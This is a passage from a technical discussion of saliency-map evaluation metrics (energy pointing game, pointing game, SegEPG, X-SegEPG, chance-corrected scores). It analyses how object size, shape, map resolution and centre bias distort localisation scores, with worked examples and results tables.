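Photographers tend to put their subjects in the middle, so a map that is bright there can score above the chance level $a$ without containing any information from the picture. For example, a map might be evenly bright over the middle quarter of the picture, half its width by half its height, and zero elsewhere. A centred box of the same proportions with $a = 0.05$ contains a fifth of the bright pixels, which gives an EPG of 0.20. A centred box with $a = 0.25$ contains all of them, which gives 1.00. Both scores are four times the chance level.

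For the pointing game, the corresponding test is to point at the centre of every picture. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, report this baseline alongside the methods they compare, both for all pictures and for a "difficult" subset that comes from the original pointing game. According to *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), a picture belongs to this subset if the object covers less than 25% of it and it also contains a distracting class. In that paper's sample, 160 of 457 boxes met both conditions.

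| Method (VGG16 network, VOC) | All pictures | Difficult subset |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Deconvolution | 67.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 56.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 76.1% |

On all VOC pictures, deconvolution, an early method that projects a network's activity back to the pixels, does worse than pointing at the centre. Grad-CAM beats the centre by 17 points on all pictures and by almost 32 on the difficult ones, even though its score is lower on the difficult ones. The choice of subset matters less on COCO, which has smaller objects. Moving from all COCO pictures to the difficult subset lowers the centre baseline from 27.8% to 19.5% and Grad-CAM from 54.2% to 49.0%, so Grad-CAM's lead grows only from 26.4 points to 29.5.

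The subset is harder both because its objects are smaller or further from the middle and because its pictures contain a distracting class. When a gradient map loses 19 points on VOC, some of the loss may come from the distracting class, for example because the map for "dog" also marks a cat. The centre baseline uses no map, so its 27-point loss comes only from object size and position. This makes it the cleaner measure of how much those two factors contribute to the scores on ordinary VOC pictures.

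A method's settings can also carry information about region size. Fong and colleagues' method, extremal perturbations, searches for the mask of a given area that keeps the class score as high as possible while the rest of the picture is blurred. The masks are nearly all-or-nothing and have no natural peak, so for the pointing game Fong and colleagues added up masks of several areas and smoothed the result. The masks covered 2.5% to 20% of the picture on VOC and 1.8% to 10% on COCO, and they say the COCO masks are smaller because its objects are smaller. That choice is sensible, but it gives the method some information about typical object size that Grad-CAM does not get.

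### A fixed margin in pixels

The pointing game's 15-pixel margin also raises the chance level. It increases the area of a square region of side $w$ by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{30}{w}\right)^2$$

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square with $a = 0.05$ has sides of about 50 pixels. The margin raises its effective area fraction, and so the chance of a random hit, from 0.05 to 0.13. For a square with $a = 0.6$, the chance rises from 0.60 to 0.83. The small square's chance level grows by a factor of 2.6 and the large one's by 1.4, so the margin reduces the ratio between them. It still widens the difference, because the large square gains 23 percentage points and the small one gains 8.

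The effect is much larger for very small objects. An object 10 pixels across becomes a target of 40 by 40 pixels, which is sixteen times as large and 94% background. A hit then means only that the peak lies near the object. That may be a reasonable requirement for a coarse map, but it is a much weaker claim than the metric's name suggests. EPG has no such margin, so a method's EPG may fall sharply on small objects while its pointing-game score changes little.

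### Boxes smaller than a cell of the map

Coarse maps have a further disadvantage on small regions that has nothing to do with chance. A single Grad-CAM cell on a ResNet-50, at 32 by 32 pixels, covers 2% of the picture. If each cell keeps a single value when the software enlarges the grid, the energy in a cell is spread evenly over those 1,024 pixels. Let $e_c$ be the share of the map's energy in cell $c$, and $f_c$ the fraction of that cell's pixels that lie inside the box. Then

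$$\mathrm{EPG} = \sum_c e_c f_c \le \max_c f_c$$

The score is a weighted average of the fractions $f_c$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A box of 16 by 16 pixels inside a single cell covers a quarter of that cell. EPG is then 0.25 even if the network uses only the object and Grad-CAM highlights only the correct cell.

The maximum score also depends on how the box aligns with the cells. A box of 32 by 32 pixels that matches a cell can reach 1.00. If the same box is shifted by half a cell in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four cells, and its maximum drops to 0.25. A box at least two cells wide and two cells high always contains a whole cell, so it can reach 1.00 in any position.

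The software usually interpolates between cells, which removes the blocks but does not restore the lost detail. With linear interpolation, a single bright cell becomes a bump 64 pixels wide. A box of 32 by 32 pixels centred on the bump contains 56% of its energy, and one of 16 by 16 contains 19%. Guided training can't lift the score above these limits, because it changes the cells' values but not their size. A gain of 0.05 on such a box could therefore be a large part of the possible improvement.

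*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) refines a coarse map in a different way. The network divides a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches, classifies each on its own and averages the results, so the patch scores form the saliency map. To get a smoother map, the method shifts the X-ray by a few pixels at a time, repeats the computation and averages the maps. Shifting by one pixel at a time takes 4,096 passes instead of one. But a small finding raises the score of every shifted patch that contains it, so the averaged map is again a bump about two patches wide. The peak now sits on the finding instead of at the centre of a patch, which should help the pointing game. EPG would benefit much less, because most of the bump still lies outside a small region.

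A finer grid relative to the object helps. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* repeated the pointing game with enlarged pictures. Many methods scored higher, and several of the weaker ones improved substantially, but the centre baseline did not improve. Chance alone cannot explain these gains, because enlarging a picture leaves the area fraction $a$ unchanged.

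### Findings on chest X-rays

Chest X-rays show the effect over a wide range of sizes, from a nodule of a few millimetres to an enlarged heart. *CLARiTy* (2025) presents a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of small patches, and evaluates it on 493 findings in 438 X-rays. A finding counts as detected if the box drawn from the heatmap has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the radiologist's box. Among findings that cover less than 0.5% of the picture, the model detected 6% with an input of 224 by 224 pixels and 17% with 512 by 512. Among findings that cover 10% or more, it detected 64% at both input sizes.

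Comparing the two input sizes helps to separate the causes. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a finding that covers 0.5% of the picture fills about one patch at the lower resolution and about five at the higher one. The finer grid almost tripled the detection rate for the smallest findings and made no difference for the largest. For findings covering 2% to 10% of the picture, the coarser grid had the higher detection rate, and it detected slightly more findings overall, 154 against 148. Resolution therefore limits the detection of small findings, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because even at 512 pixels the smallest findings were detected far less often than the largest.

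Another part of the gap comes from the way IoU treats an error of position. If the predicted box has the right size but lies $d$ pixels to one side of a square box of side $w$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

A horizontal error of 10 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82 for a box 100 pixels wide and 0.33 for one 20 pixels wide. The first counts as a detection and the second as a miss, although the heatmap is off by the same distance in both. EPG has no detection threshold, but a small shift can move a compact bright spot completely out of a small box.

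*Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) found a similar pattern with Grad-CAM. The highest input resolution gave clearly the best detections for nodules, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and masses, the three findings with the smallest boxes. Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), which has the largest boxes, was detected best at 256 by 256 pixels and second worst at 1,024 by 1,024. However, the networks at different resolutions were trained separately, so the better scores for nodules may reflect both a finer map and a classifier that had learned to see nodules barely visible in smaller images.

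Small findings are also harder to recognise, for both people and networks. But Grad-CAM falls furthest behind radiologists on findings that are small or irregular in shape, which suggests that the maps have a further weakness beyond this shared difficulty. Averages over different findings are therefore hard to interpret, and Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, warn against comparing classes whose boxes differ greatly in size.

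### What a correlation of 0.82 can establish

Sauter and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from guidance research. They plotted EPG against box size for a B-cos network fine-tuned on COCO, with maps at the input layer. They measured box size as the number of pixels in the 224 by 224 image covered by at least one box of the class. The correlation was 0.82, so a linear fit would explain about two thirds of the variation in EPG. Dividing each score by the square root of the box area reduced the correlation to 0.17. They conclude that EPG unfairly favours larger boxes, and hence larger objects.

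Their argument has three steps:

1. On a given map, a larger box gives a higher EPG.
2. Pictures with larger boxes therefore get higher scores, as the correlation confirms.
3. These higher scores do not reflect better explanations, so the metric is biased.

EPG cannot fall as the box grows, because enlarging the box adds only non-negative values to the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. It stays the same if the added pixels are all zero, so Sauter and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that EPG is "bound to increase by definition".

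The second step does not follow from the first, because enlarging a box around one object leaves the map unchanged, while another picture with a larger object has its own map. A perfect map scores 1 at any object size. In the mixture model, a map with $s = 0.9$ on an object that covers 5% of the picture scores 0.905, while a map with $s = 0.3$ on an object that covers 60% scores 0.72. The second step also requires that maps have a good deal of stray energy, and that where this energy falls depends little on where the object is. This premise is plausible for most attribution methods, but it is a claim about maps and does not follow from the definition of EPG. Where it holds, larger regions do get higher scores for maps of equal quality.

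We would expect this correlation if the premise were true and no other effect were present. Suppose that area fractions average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that $s$ averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15 and is unrelated to size. The mixture model then predicts a correlation of 0.83 between $a$ and EPG. These inputs are invented, and other values would give other results, but the example shows that arithmetic alone could produce a correlation as high as the one Sauter and colleagues found.

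A genuine difference between large and small objects could also explain why larger regions score higher, which is a problem for the third step. After a photograph has shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a bus still has windows, wheels and a number plate, while a distant bird may be a dark smudge. The bus itself gives a network more evidence to use, but for the bird the network may have to rely on the sky or a branch, and a faithful map would then show low energy inside the box. The difference is especially clear in MedicalPatchNet, whose result is an unweighted average over 64 patches. A finding that fills twenty patches can contribute twenty moderate patch scores, but one that fits into a single patch needs a very high score there to outweigh the other 63. If large objects do supply more of the evidence, their higher scores on the metric correctly reflect that.

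Several other things vary with box size in COCO. Coarse maps do worst on the smallest objects, although this matters less for the detailed input-layer maps that Sauter and colleagues used. Size also correlates with class, since buses tend to be large and forks small, and a network may have learned one class better than the other. Ten small birds spread over a picture can cover as many pixels as one dog, so a large region is not always a large object. One correlation over all pictures mixes these influences, and it comes from a single run of one model with one attribution method. Its small p-value makes coincidence unlikely but does not show what causes the correlation.

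To separate them, one could photograph or paste the same object at several sizes against the same background. This would hold the class and surroundings constant, and running the classifier at a higher resolution for the smaller versions would restore most of the lost detail. If EPG still rose with size along the line $s + (1-s)a$, the case for a bias would be much stronger. Without such an experiment, the arithmetic shows only that an uninformative map has an expected score of at least $a$, and that a score can be at most $1-a$ above $a$.

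### Two models on the same pictures

Guidance studies mostly compare a guided model with its baseline on the same test pictures, and this removes part of the problem. Both models face the same regions, the same centred subjects and, if their maps have the same grid, the same cap from resolution. In the mixture model, the difference between their scores on a picture is

$$\mathrm{EPG}_{\text{guided}} - \mathrm{EPG}_{\text{baseline}} = (1-a)\,(s_{\text{guided}} - s_{\text{baseline}})$$

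The difference has the right sign on every picture whose region leaves some background, because $1-a$ is then positive. A guided model therefore can't score higher than its baseline merely because the objects are large.

The size of the difference still depends on $a$. For example, a test set might have $a = 0.05$ for half of its regions and $a = 0.6$ for the other half. If one guided model raises $s$ by 0.30 only on the large regions, its mean EPG rises by 0.060. If another raises $s$ by 0.15 only on the small regions, its mean EPG rises by 0.071. The second model ranks higher although its average improvement in $s$ is half as large. Ranking guided models by mean EPG therefore favours those that improve on small objects, even though the EPG scores themselves are higher for large ones.

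Gains on different datasets are even harder to compare. COCO's objects are generally smaller than VOC's, so the same improvement in $s$ should produce a larger EPG gain on COCO. Gains from guidance at the input layer and at the last layer are also hard to compare, even on the same images, because the last layer's coarse maps cannot score as high on small boxes. Reporting gains separately for small, medium and large regions would avoid most of these problems without requiring a new metric.

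## Bounding boxes, object outlines and what each score misses

If the map for a bicycle highlights only the road visible between the wheels, EPG is 1 even though no energy lies on the bicycle, because the bounding box includes that piece of road. SegEPG and X-SegEPG correct this by using the object's outline, but both scores still depend on the object's size and shape.

### Two scores based on the outline

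Let $S$ be the outline mask, with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $M$ the box mask. Rao and colleagues introduced SegEPG in the appendix to their guidance study, where they call it both "On-object EPG" and "Segmentation EPG". It is the share of the positive values inside the box that lies on the object:

$$\mathrm{SegEPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} S_{hw}\,A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^+_{hw}}$$

Rao and colleagues used SegEPG to test whether a network guided with boxes highlights the object or just fills the box. Energy outside the box is irrelevant to that question and, as they point out, does not affect the score. They could compute SegEPG only on the part of the VOC test set that has outline masks. Such masks are scarce because they are expensive. Song, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Box-driven Class-wise Region Masking and Filling Rate Guided Loss*, cite an estimate that an outline costs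 about 15 times as much as a box.

Sauter and colleagues object that a map can score 1 on SegEPG even if most of its energy lies outside the box. Their alternative, X-SegEPG, divides by the positive values of the whole image:

$$\mathrm{X\text{-}SegEPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} S_{hw}\,A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}}$$

Three maps on a 10-by-10 grid show how the scores differ. The box covers 20 cells, the object fills 8 of them, and each map has a total energy of 10.

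| Map | EPG | SegEPG | X-SegEPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy in the box, none on the object | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 unit on the object, 9 outside the box | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| All energy on the object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first map gets a perfect EPG score, and the second gets a perfect SegEPG score. X-SegEPG reaches 1 only when every positive value lies on the object but, like EPG, it does not measure how much of the object the map covers.

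### X-SegEPG is the product of the other two

Multiplying EPG by SegEPG cancels the energy inside the box:

$$\frac{\sum M A^+}{\sum A^+}\times\frac{\sum S A^+}{\sum M A^+} = \frac{\sum S A^+}{\sum A^+} = \mathrm{X\text{-}SegEPG}$$

This holds for every image where the outline lies within the box and the box contains some positive energy. If the box contains none, SegEPG is undefined and the other two scores are zero.

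An image's EPG and SegEPG therefore determine its X-SegEPG, but different pairs of scores can give the same X-SegEPG. For example, an X-SegEPG of 0.16 can come from an EPG of 0.8 and a SegEPG of 0.2, which means that most of the energy is on the background near the object. It can also come from an EPG of 0.2 and a SegEPG of 0.8, which means that most of the energy is elsewhere in the image. We would expect the second pattern from a shortcut far from the object, such as a caption in the corner.

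The distinction also matters for guided models, because training with the Energy loss on boxes raises EPG directly but does not directly reward energy on the object over energy on the background in the box. If training raises EPG from 0.4 to 0.7 and leaves SegEPG at 0.5, X-SegEPG rises from 0.20 to 0.35, even though the share of the box's energy that falls on the object has not changed. A gain in SegEPG would be better evidence that the map has moved towards the object itself.

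Sauter and colleagues computed all three scores on 100 COCO test images, each with a single class, for a B-cos network guided at the input layer.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EPG | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| SegEPG | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| X-SegEPG | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The product of the first two means is 0.12, not 0.16. The identity holds for each image, and the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance. The covariance must therefore be about 0.04, so EPG and SegEPG tend to rise together across images. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of about 0.77. This inference assumes that each mean was taken over the same 100 images. Rounding in the figures alone would allow a correlation anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.96.

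Better maps would produce this pattern. The mixture model of the previous section shows this for a box with $a = 0.2$ and an object that fills half of it. When the share $s$ of energy that the object attracts rises from 0 to 0.5, EPG rises from 0.20 to 0.60 and SegEPG from 0.50 to 0.92. But differences between objects could produce the pattern too, and the three averages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. For example, a bus that fills both the picture and its box raises both scores without any improvement in the map.

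Sauter and colleagues conclude from the low mean that X-SegEPG is more realistic and that the other two scores are "overly optimistic". The low mean doesn't support this, because a product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed either of them, so X-SegEPG would have had the lowest mean for any network and any set of maps. To show that one score is more accurate, researchers would need images for which they know how much the network relies on the object. They could then check which score follows that reliance most closely. The better argument for X-SegEPG is that it penalises both faults in the three-map example.

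### An older name for the same formula

X-SegEPG, proposed in 2024, has the same formula as relevance mass accuracy, which Arras and colleagues proposed in 2020. They also computed it with object outlines rather than bounding boxes.

Other papers use the ratio under other names. *Playing the network backward* computes it with pixel masks and calls it attribution localization, crediting it to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who used boxes in 2020. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical data, reports one minus the ratio as the "false positive attribution rate". *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the ratio to disturbances in electrical power, where the region is a stretch of the signal rather than part of an image. The name does not show which mask a paper used, so readers comparing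 results have to check.

How the values are processed before the division also matters. Arras and colleagues tried ten rules for merging colour channels, and those that add up squared values worked best for mass accuracy. Squaring gives strong pixels more weight. If one object pixel holds 3 and three background pixels hold 1 each, the object's share is 3/6 = 0.50 with plain values and 9/12 = 0.75 with squares. Their best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, averaged 0.85 on questions about a single object. That figure can't be compared with the 0.16 on COCO, because the preprocessing, the network and the pictures all differ.

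### Outlines also vary in size

Let $\varphi$ be the filling rate, the share of the box that the object covers. The outline then covers $\varphi a$ of the picture. A uniform map scores $a$ on EPG, $\varphi$ on SegEPG and $\varphi a$ on X-SegEPG.

Song and colleagues estimated filling rates to train segmentation networks from boxes. In their examples, a bus fills 80% of its box, a sheep about 60% and a bicycle 20%. The class averages are approximate because they come from automatically generated outlines. Filling rates also vary within a class. An aeroplane fills more of its box from some angles than others, so Song and colleagues divided each class into three groups. With their rates for buses and bicycles, a uniform map would get the following scores.

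| Object | Box, $a$ | EPG | SegEPG | X-SegEPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, close | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Bus, distant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Bicycle, close | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Bicycle, distant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Using outlines instead of boxes lowers the chance level everywhere, but it still depends on size. In these examples, the highest chance level is 12 times the lowest for EPG and 48 times for X-SegEPG, because X-SegEPG depends on shape as well as size. The chance level of SegEPG depends only on shape. For maps of equal quality, with $s = 0.3$, X-SegEPG would be 0.64 on the close bus and 0.31 on the distant bicycle.

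The filling rate also makes the mean SegEPG of 0.33 on COCO look odd. A uniform map would score the average filling rate, and Song and colleagues used 0.6 when they tried a single rate for all VOC classes. If the 100 COCO objects filled their boxes to a similar degree, then within those boxes the guided network's maps put a smaller share of their energy on the object than a uniform map would. Rao and colleagues plotted SegEPG for VOC on a scale from 55% to 85%. The 100 images may have contained many thin objects, the maps may have highlighted the edges of objects from the outside, or the masks and maps may have been misaligned. Sauter and colleagues give no filling rates, so their figures don't show which explanation is right.

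Arras and colleagues give evidence of how scores vary with outline size. Their images measure 128 by 128 pixels, and the outlines of single target objects range from 40 to 2,040 pixels, or 0.2% to 12.5% of the image. They recomputed the scores for objects of at least 1,000 pixels.

| Method | Mass accuracy, all objects | Objects of at least 1,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.91 |
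| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Every score rises, most of all for the gradient. Chance explains little of this, because a uniform map's score would rise only from an average of 0.03 to between 0.06 and 0.12. Arras and colleagues attribute the rise to easier questions, since the selection leaves out small objects and many that are partly hidden by others. For Grad-CAM, the grid is probably another cause. The network's four convolutional layers reduce the picture to 7 by 7 cells of about 330 pixels each, while the small objects average 189 pixels. Even in the right cell, most of the energy must then fall outside the outline.

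A second comparison changes the mask and keeps the maps almost the same. For the complex questions, the strictest masks average 837 pixels and the masks of all objects average 2,650. Moving from the strictest masks to the all-object masks raises Grad-CAM's score from 0.15 to 0.34 and layer-wise relevance propagation's from 0.82 to 0.96. A uniform map's score would rise from 0.05 to 0.16. Part of each increase comes simply from the larger mask, but some of it reflects energy on other objects that may have helped the network answer, which the strictest mask counts as an error.

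### Bicycles and skis

Thin objects benefit most from an outline, because their boxes contain the most background. But small errors also lower an outline-based score most on thin objects. If a map has the shape of a ski 4 pixels wide but is shifted 2 pixels to one side, half of its energy falls outside the outline. For a bus 100 pixels wide, the same shift puts 2% of the energy outside.

Coarse maps do even worse, because their grid limits the score on thin outlines as it does on small boxes. For example, a ski might run diagonally across a box of 96 by 96 pixels, on a Grad-CAM map with cells of 32 by 32 pixels. If the box lines up with the grid, it contains nine whole cells, so EPG can reach 1. But the ski covers at most about 17% of any cell. If the energy is spread evenly within each cell, X-SegEPG can't exceed about 0.17, even when the network uses only the ski and the map highlights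 only the right cells.

The mask is also less certain for such objects. An annotator may trace a bicycle's wheel as a solid disc or leave out the gaps between the spokes, and the two choices give very different areas. Shrinking the mask to the network's input size adds another choice. Arras and colleagues kept every pixel that the object touched even slightly, which widens the outline a little. One extra pixel on each side barely changes a large cube but makes a ski 4 pixels wide 50% wider.

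### Useful evidence just outside the outline

A network often recognises a shape by its edge, which is a contrast between the object and its background, so a faithful map may well highlight pixels just outside the outline. EPG usually counts these pixels as correct because they lie in the box, whereas both outline-based scores count them as errors. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their masks leave out shadows, and that a network could use these shadows or a strip of background around an object to identify its shape.

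They tested this concern with questions about colour, which a network can answer only from the object itself. If evidence outside the outline had mattered much for the other questions, scores should have been clearly higher on the colour questions, but for the three best methods they rose by at most 0.02. The outline therefore seems to contain most of what the network used in these scenes, although the scenes were designed so that an object's surroundings are uninformative.

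In photographs, useful evidence can lie well outside the object. Sauter and colleagues asked people whether six pictures showed a real car or a toy, first showing them a crop of the car and then the full image, and collected 110 responses. Participants changed their answer 99 times after seeing the full image, and 80% of those changes were from wrong to right. The researchers had picked the six pictures because context seemed necessary, so the result is weak evidence of how often it is. But the result is in tension with X-SegEPG, which they propose in the same paper and which counts all use of context as an error.

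A margin around the outline would give credit for evidence at the edge. It would also favour thin objects, much as the pointing game's 15-pixel margin favours small ones. Adding 4 pixels on each side would triple the width of a 4-pixel-wide ski but widen a 100-pixel-wide bus by only 8%.

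## Ways to correct a localisation score for region size

A corrected score should give one fixed value to every map without information about the object and another to every map with all its energy on the object, whatever the size of the region. Nearly all real maps lie between these two extremes, and several published scores that treat both extremes correctly still rate the maps in between very differently on small and large regions. Readers should also be able to tell from the score alone whether a map is poor or good.

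### Three formulas on a small and a large region

Two regions in a 224 by 224 pixel picture are enough to test a formula. One covers 1% of the picture (about 502 pixels) and the other covers 64% (about 32,113 pixels). The test uses a uniform map, a perfect map, and a map from the mixture model in which the object attracts 30% of the energy ($s = 0.3$).

| Score | Uniform, 1% | Uniform, 64% | $s=0.3$, 1% | $s=0.3$, 64% | Perfect, 1% | Perfect, 64% |
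|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG, uncorrected | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| EPG / √(pixels in region) | 0.00045 | 0.0036 | 0.014 | 0.0042 | 0.045 | 0.0056 |
| EPG / $a$ | 1 | 1 | 30.7 | 1.17 | 100 | 1.56 |
| (EPG − $a$) / (1 − $a$) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

Sauter and colleagues proposed the division by the square root, which cut the correlation between score and box size from 0.82 to 0.17. It fails at both extremes in the table, where a perfect map scores eight times as much on the small region as on the large one, and a uniform map does the reverse. The mediocre map scores 0.014 on the small region, which is more than the perfect map's 0.0056 on the large one. The values are also hard to interpret because they depend on the resolution. At 448 by 448 pixels, the same region has four times as many pixels, so the score halves.

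The two errors have opposite signs, so they can cancel and leave a low correlation with size even when the score is unfair. Suppose a test set has 27 pictures with the small region and 27 with the large one, and in each group two maps are perfect and 25 are uniform. The average score is then 0.0037 in both groups, and the correlation with size is exactly zero. Yet every map would have scored eight times higher or lower on a region of the other size. A score drawn at random would also have no correlation with size, and a fair score might have one, since maps may really be better on large objects.

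Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, divided EPG by $a$ to give more weight to small objects, which they considered harder to locate. A uniform map scores 1 at every size, so a score of 3 means the region holds three times its proportional share of the energy. But the maximum is $1/a$, which is 100 on the small region and 1.56 on the large one, so a score of 1.5 may be nearly perfect or very poor, depending on the region's size.

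Averages of EPG divided by $a$ depend heavily on the smallest regions. In an average of 99 perfect maps on large regions and one on a small region, the small region can supply 39% of the total. The weighting can also change how methods rank. In a test of a VGG16 network on ImageNet, guided backpropagation came second of nine methods on EPG, with 0.710, but sixth on EPG divided by $a$.

EPG, the square-root version and EPG divided by $a$ can all be written as EPG divided by $a^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ equal to 0, ½ and 1 respectively (apart from a constant factor in the square-root version). A uniform map then scores $a^{1-\alpha}$ and a perfect map scores $a^{-\alpha}$. The uniform map's score is independent of region size only when $\alpha = 1$, and the perfect map's only when $\alpha = 0$. Sauter and colleagues call for more experiments to find the right $\alpha$, but no value can make both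 scores independent of size.

### Subtracting the chance level

The remaining formula in the table subtracts the chance level and divides by the largest possible improvement on it:

$$\mathrm{EPG}_c = \frac{\mathrm{EPG} - a}{1 - a}$$

This is a standard correction for chance, with the same form as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters. Substituting $\mathrm{EPG} = s + (1-s)a$ gives $\mathrm{EPG}_c = s$, so the corrected score is the share of energy that the object attracts. The correction works for any metric whose chance level is known. For X-SegEPG that level is $\varphi a$, where $\varphi$ is the filling rate, and a map with $s = 0.3$ has a corrected score of 0.3 on both the close bus and the distant bicycle of the previous section.

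The correction magnifies small differences in EPG when the region is large. When $a = 0.95$, a change of 0.02 in EPG changes the corrected score by 0.4, so a few close-ups can dominate an average. The correction also penalises maps that miss the object more heavily when the region is large. If all the energy lies on a distant shortcut, EPG is 0 and the corrected score is $-a/(1-a)$, which is −0.01 on the small region and −1.78 on the large one. Replacing negative scores with zero brings the size effect back. A map with one bright pixel in a random place scores 1 with probability $a$ and $-a/(1-a)$ otherwise, which averages to 0. With the negative scores set to zero, the average is $a$, the same as for uncorrected EPG.

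Pooling the pictures before dividing makes the result more stable:

$$\frac{\text{mean EPG} - \text{mean } a}{1 - \text{mean } a}$$

In the mixture model, this is an average of $s$ in which each picture has weight $1-a$, so close-ups count for little. On a fixed set of pictures it is a rescaling of mean EPG, so it can never change the order of two models, whereas correcting each picture's score before averaging can. In the earlier example of two guided models, mean EPG favoured the one that improved only on small regions. The average of the corrected scores rises by 0.075 for that model and by 0.15 for the one that improved on large regions, which matches their average gains in $s$.

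### Contrast between region and background

Three other scores start from the contrast between the region and the rest of the picture, meaning the average energy per pixel inside the region divided by the average outside it:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{EPG}/a}{(1-\mathrm{EPG})/(1-a)}$$

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used the inverse, $1/\rho$, to measure how much a classifier relied on context. Kohlbrenner and colleagues dropped that ratio because it causes numerical problems at extreme box sizes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Evaluate Performance of Multi-modal Semantic Localization*, studied how to find the part of a large aerial or satellite image that matches a sentence. They scaled $\rho$ to between 0 and 1 with $1 - e^{-0.694\rho}$, where the constant is chosen so that a uniform map scores 0.5. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, took the logarithm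 to base 2 and called the result the energy lift. A lift of one bit means that the region's pixels are on average twice as bright as the others. Mixing 1% of a uniform map into each saliency map keeps the lift finite.

| Score | Uniform, 1% | Uniform, 64% | $s=0.3$, 1% | $s=0.3$, 64% | Perfect, 1% | Perfect, 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\rho$ (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
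| $1 - e^{-0.694\rho}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy lift, in bits | 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 7.3 |

The inverse ratio and the exponential score both meet the two conditions for uniform and perfect maps, but they don't give the map with $s = 0.3$ a constant score. That map's contrast is 44 on the small region and 1.7 on the large one, and no rescaling of $\rho$ can remove the difference. The exponential score also saturates. The regions in the test set of Yuan and colleagues cover 6.8% of the image on average, and at that size a map with $s = 0.3$ scores 0.99, so the score barely distinguishes it from a perfect map. Jaheen acknowledges that the maximum energy lift rises as lesions shrink, and therefore also adjusts for lesion area in a regression.

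Contrast may still be the right measure. The corrected EPG looks ideal in the first table partly because the table defines maps of equal quality as maps with equal $s$. It would be just as reasonable to call two maps equally good if both make the object's pixels twice as bright as the background. Such maps have a contrast of 2 at any size, but their corrected EPG is 0.01 on the small region and 0.39 on the large one. Which score is fair depends on whether $s$ or $\rho$ tends to stay constant in real maps as objects grow.

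Kohlbrenner and colleagues report the score of a uniform map, which equals the mean area fraction, both for all boxes and for boxes covering at most 25% of the picture. This allows a rough check. The rows below are for the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that scored highest on EPG divided by $a$. This version is a composite, which applies different rules in different layers. The last two columns are calculated from the averages in the columns before them.

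| Pictures | Mean $a$ | EPG | Corrected EPG | Contrast $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, boxes up to 25% | 0.100 | 0.307 | 0.23 | 4.0 |
| VOC, all boxes | 0.322 | 0.532 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, boxes up to 25% | 0.128 | 0.397 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet, all boxes | 0.547 | 0.714 | 0.37 | 2.1 |

On both datasets, corrected EPG is lower for small boxes, while contrast is higher. Real maps seem to lie between the two models, so corrected EPG probably still favours large regions a little, and contrast favours small ones. But the correction removes most of the size effect. From small VOC boxes to all VOC boxes, EPG rises by 0.23 and corrected EPG by 0.08. Some of the remaining rise may be due to better maps on larger objects.

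The choice of score also affects how the datasets in the table compare. The ImageNet maps score much higher than the VOC maps on EPG (0.71 against 0.53) but much lower on EPG divided by $a$ (1.90 against 2.72). The corrected scores are fairly close, at 0.37 and 0.31. The two datasets also had different networks, a VGG16 and the shallower CaffeNet, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the images.

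### Reference maps that are not uniform

Subtracting $a$ assumes that an uninformative map spreads its energy evenly, but a map that always highlights the middle of the picture is just as uninformative. The correction extends easily to this case. If $q$ is the share of a reference map's energy that falls inside the region, then

$$\mathrm{EPG}_q = \frac{\mathrm{EPG} - q}{1 - q}$$

gives the reference map a score of 0 and a perfect map a score of 1. When stray energy follows the reference map, it also returns $s$.

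Research on human gaze has long faced the same problem, because people look near the middle of almost any picture. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) tests models that predict where people look against a centre map, a bell-shaped spot whose width is a quarter of the image. If this map is used as the reference for EPG, two regions of the same area can get different corrected scores. A square box with $a = 0.05$ contains 13% of the map's energy in the middle of the picture and 1.4% in a corner. If the EPG is 0.30 in both places, the corrected score is 0.26 for both with the uniform reference, but 0.19 in the middle and 0.29 in the corner with the centre map.

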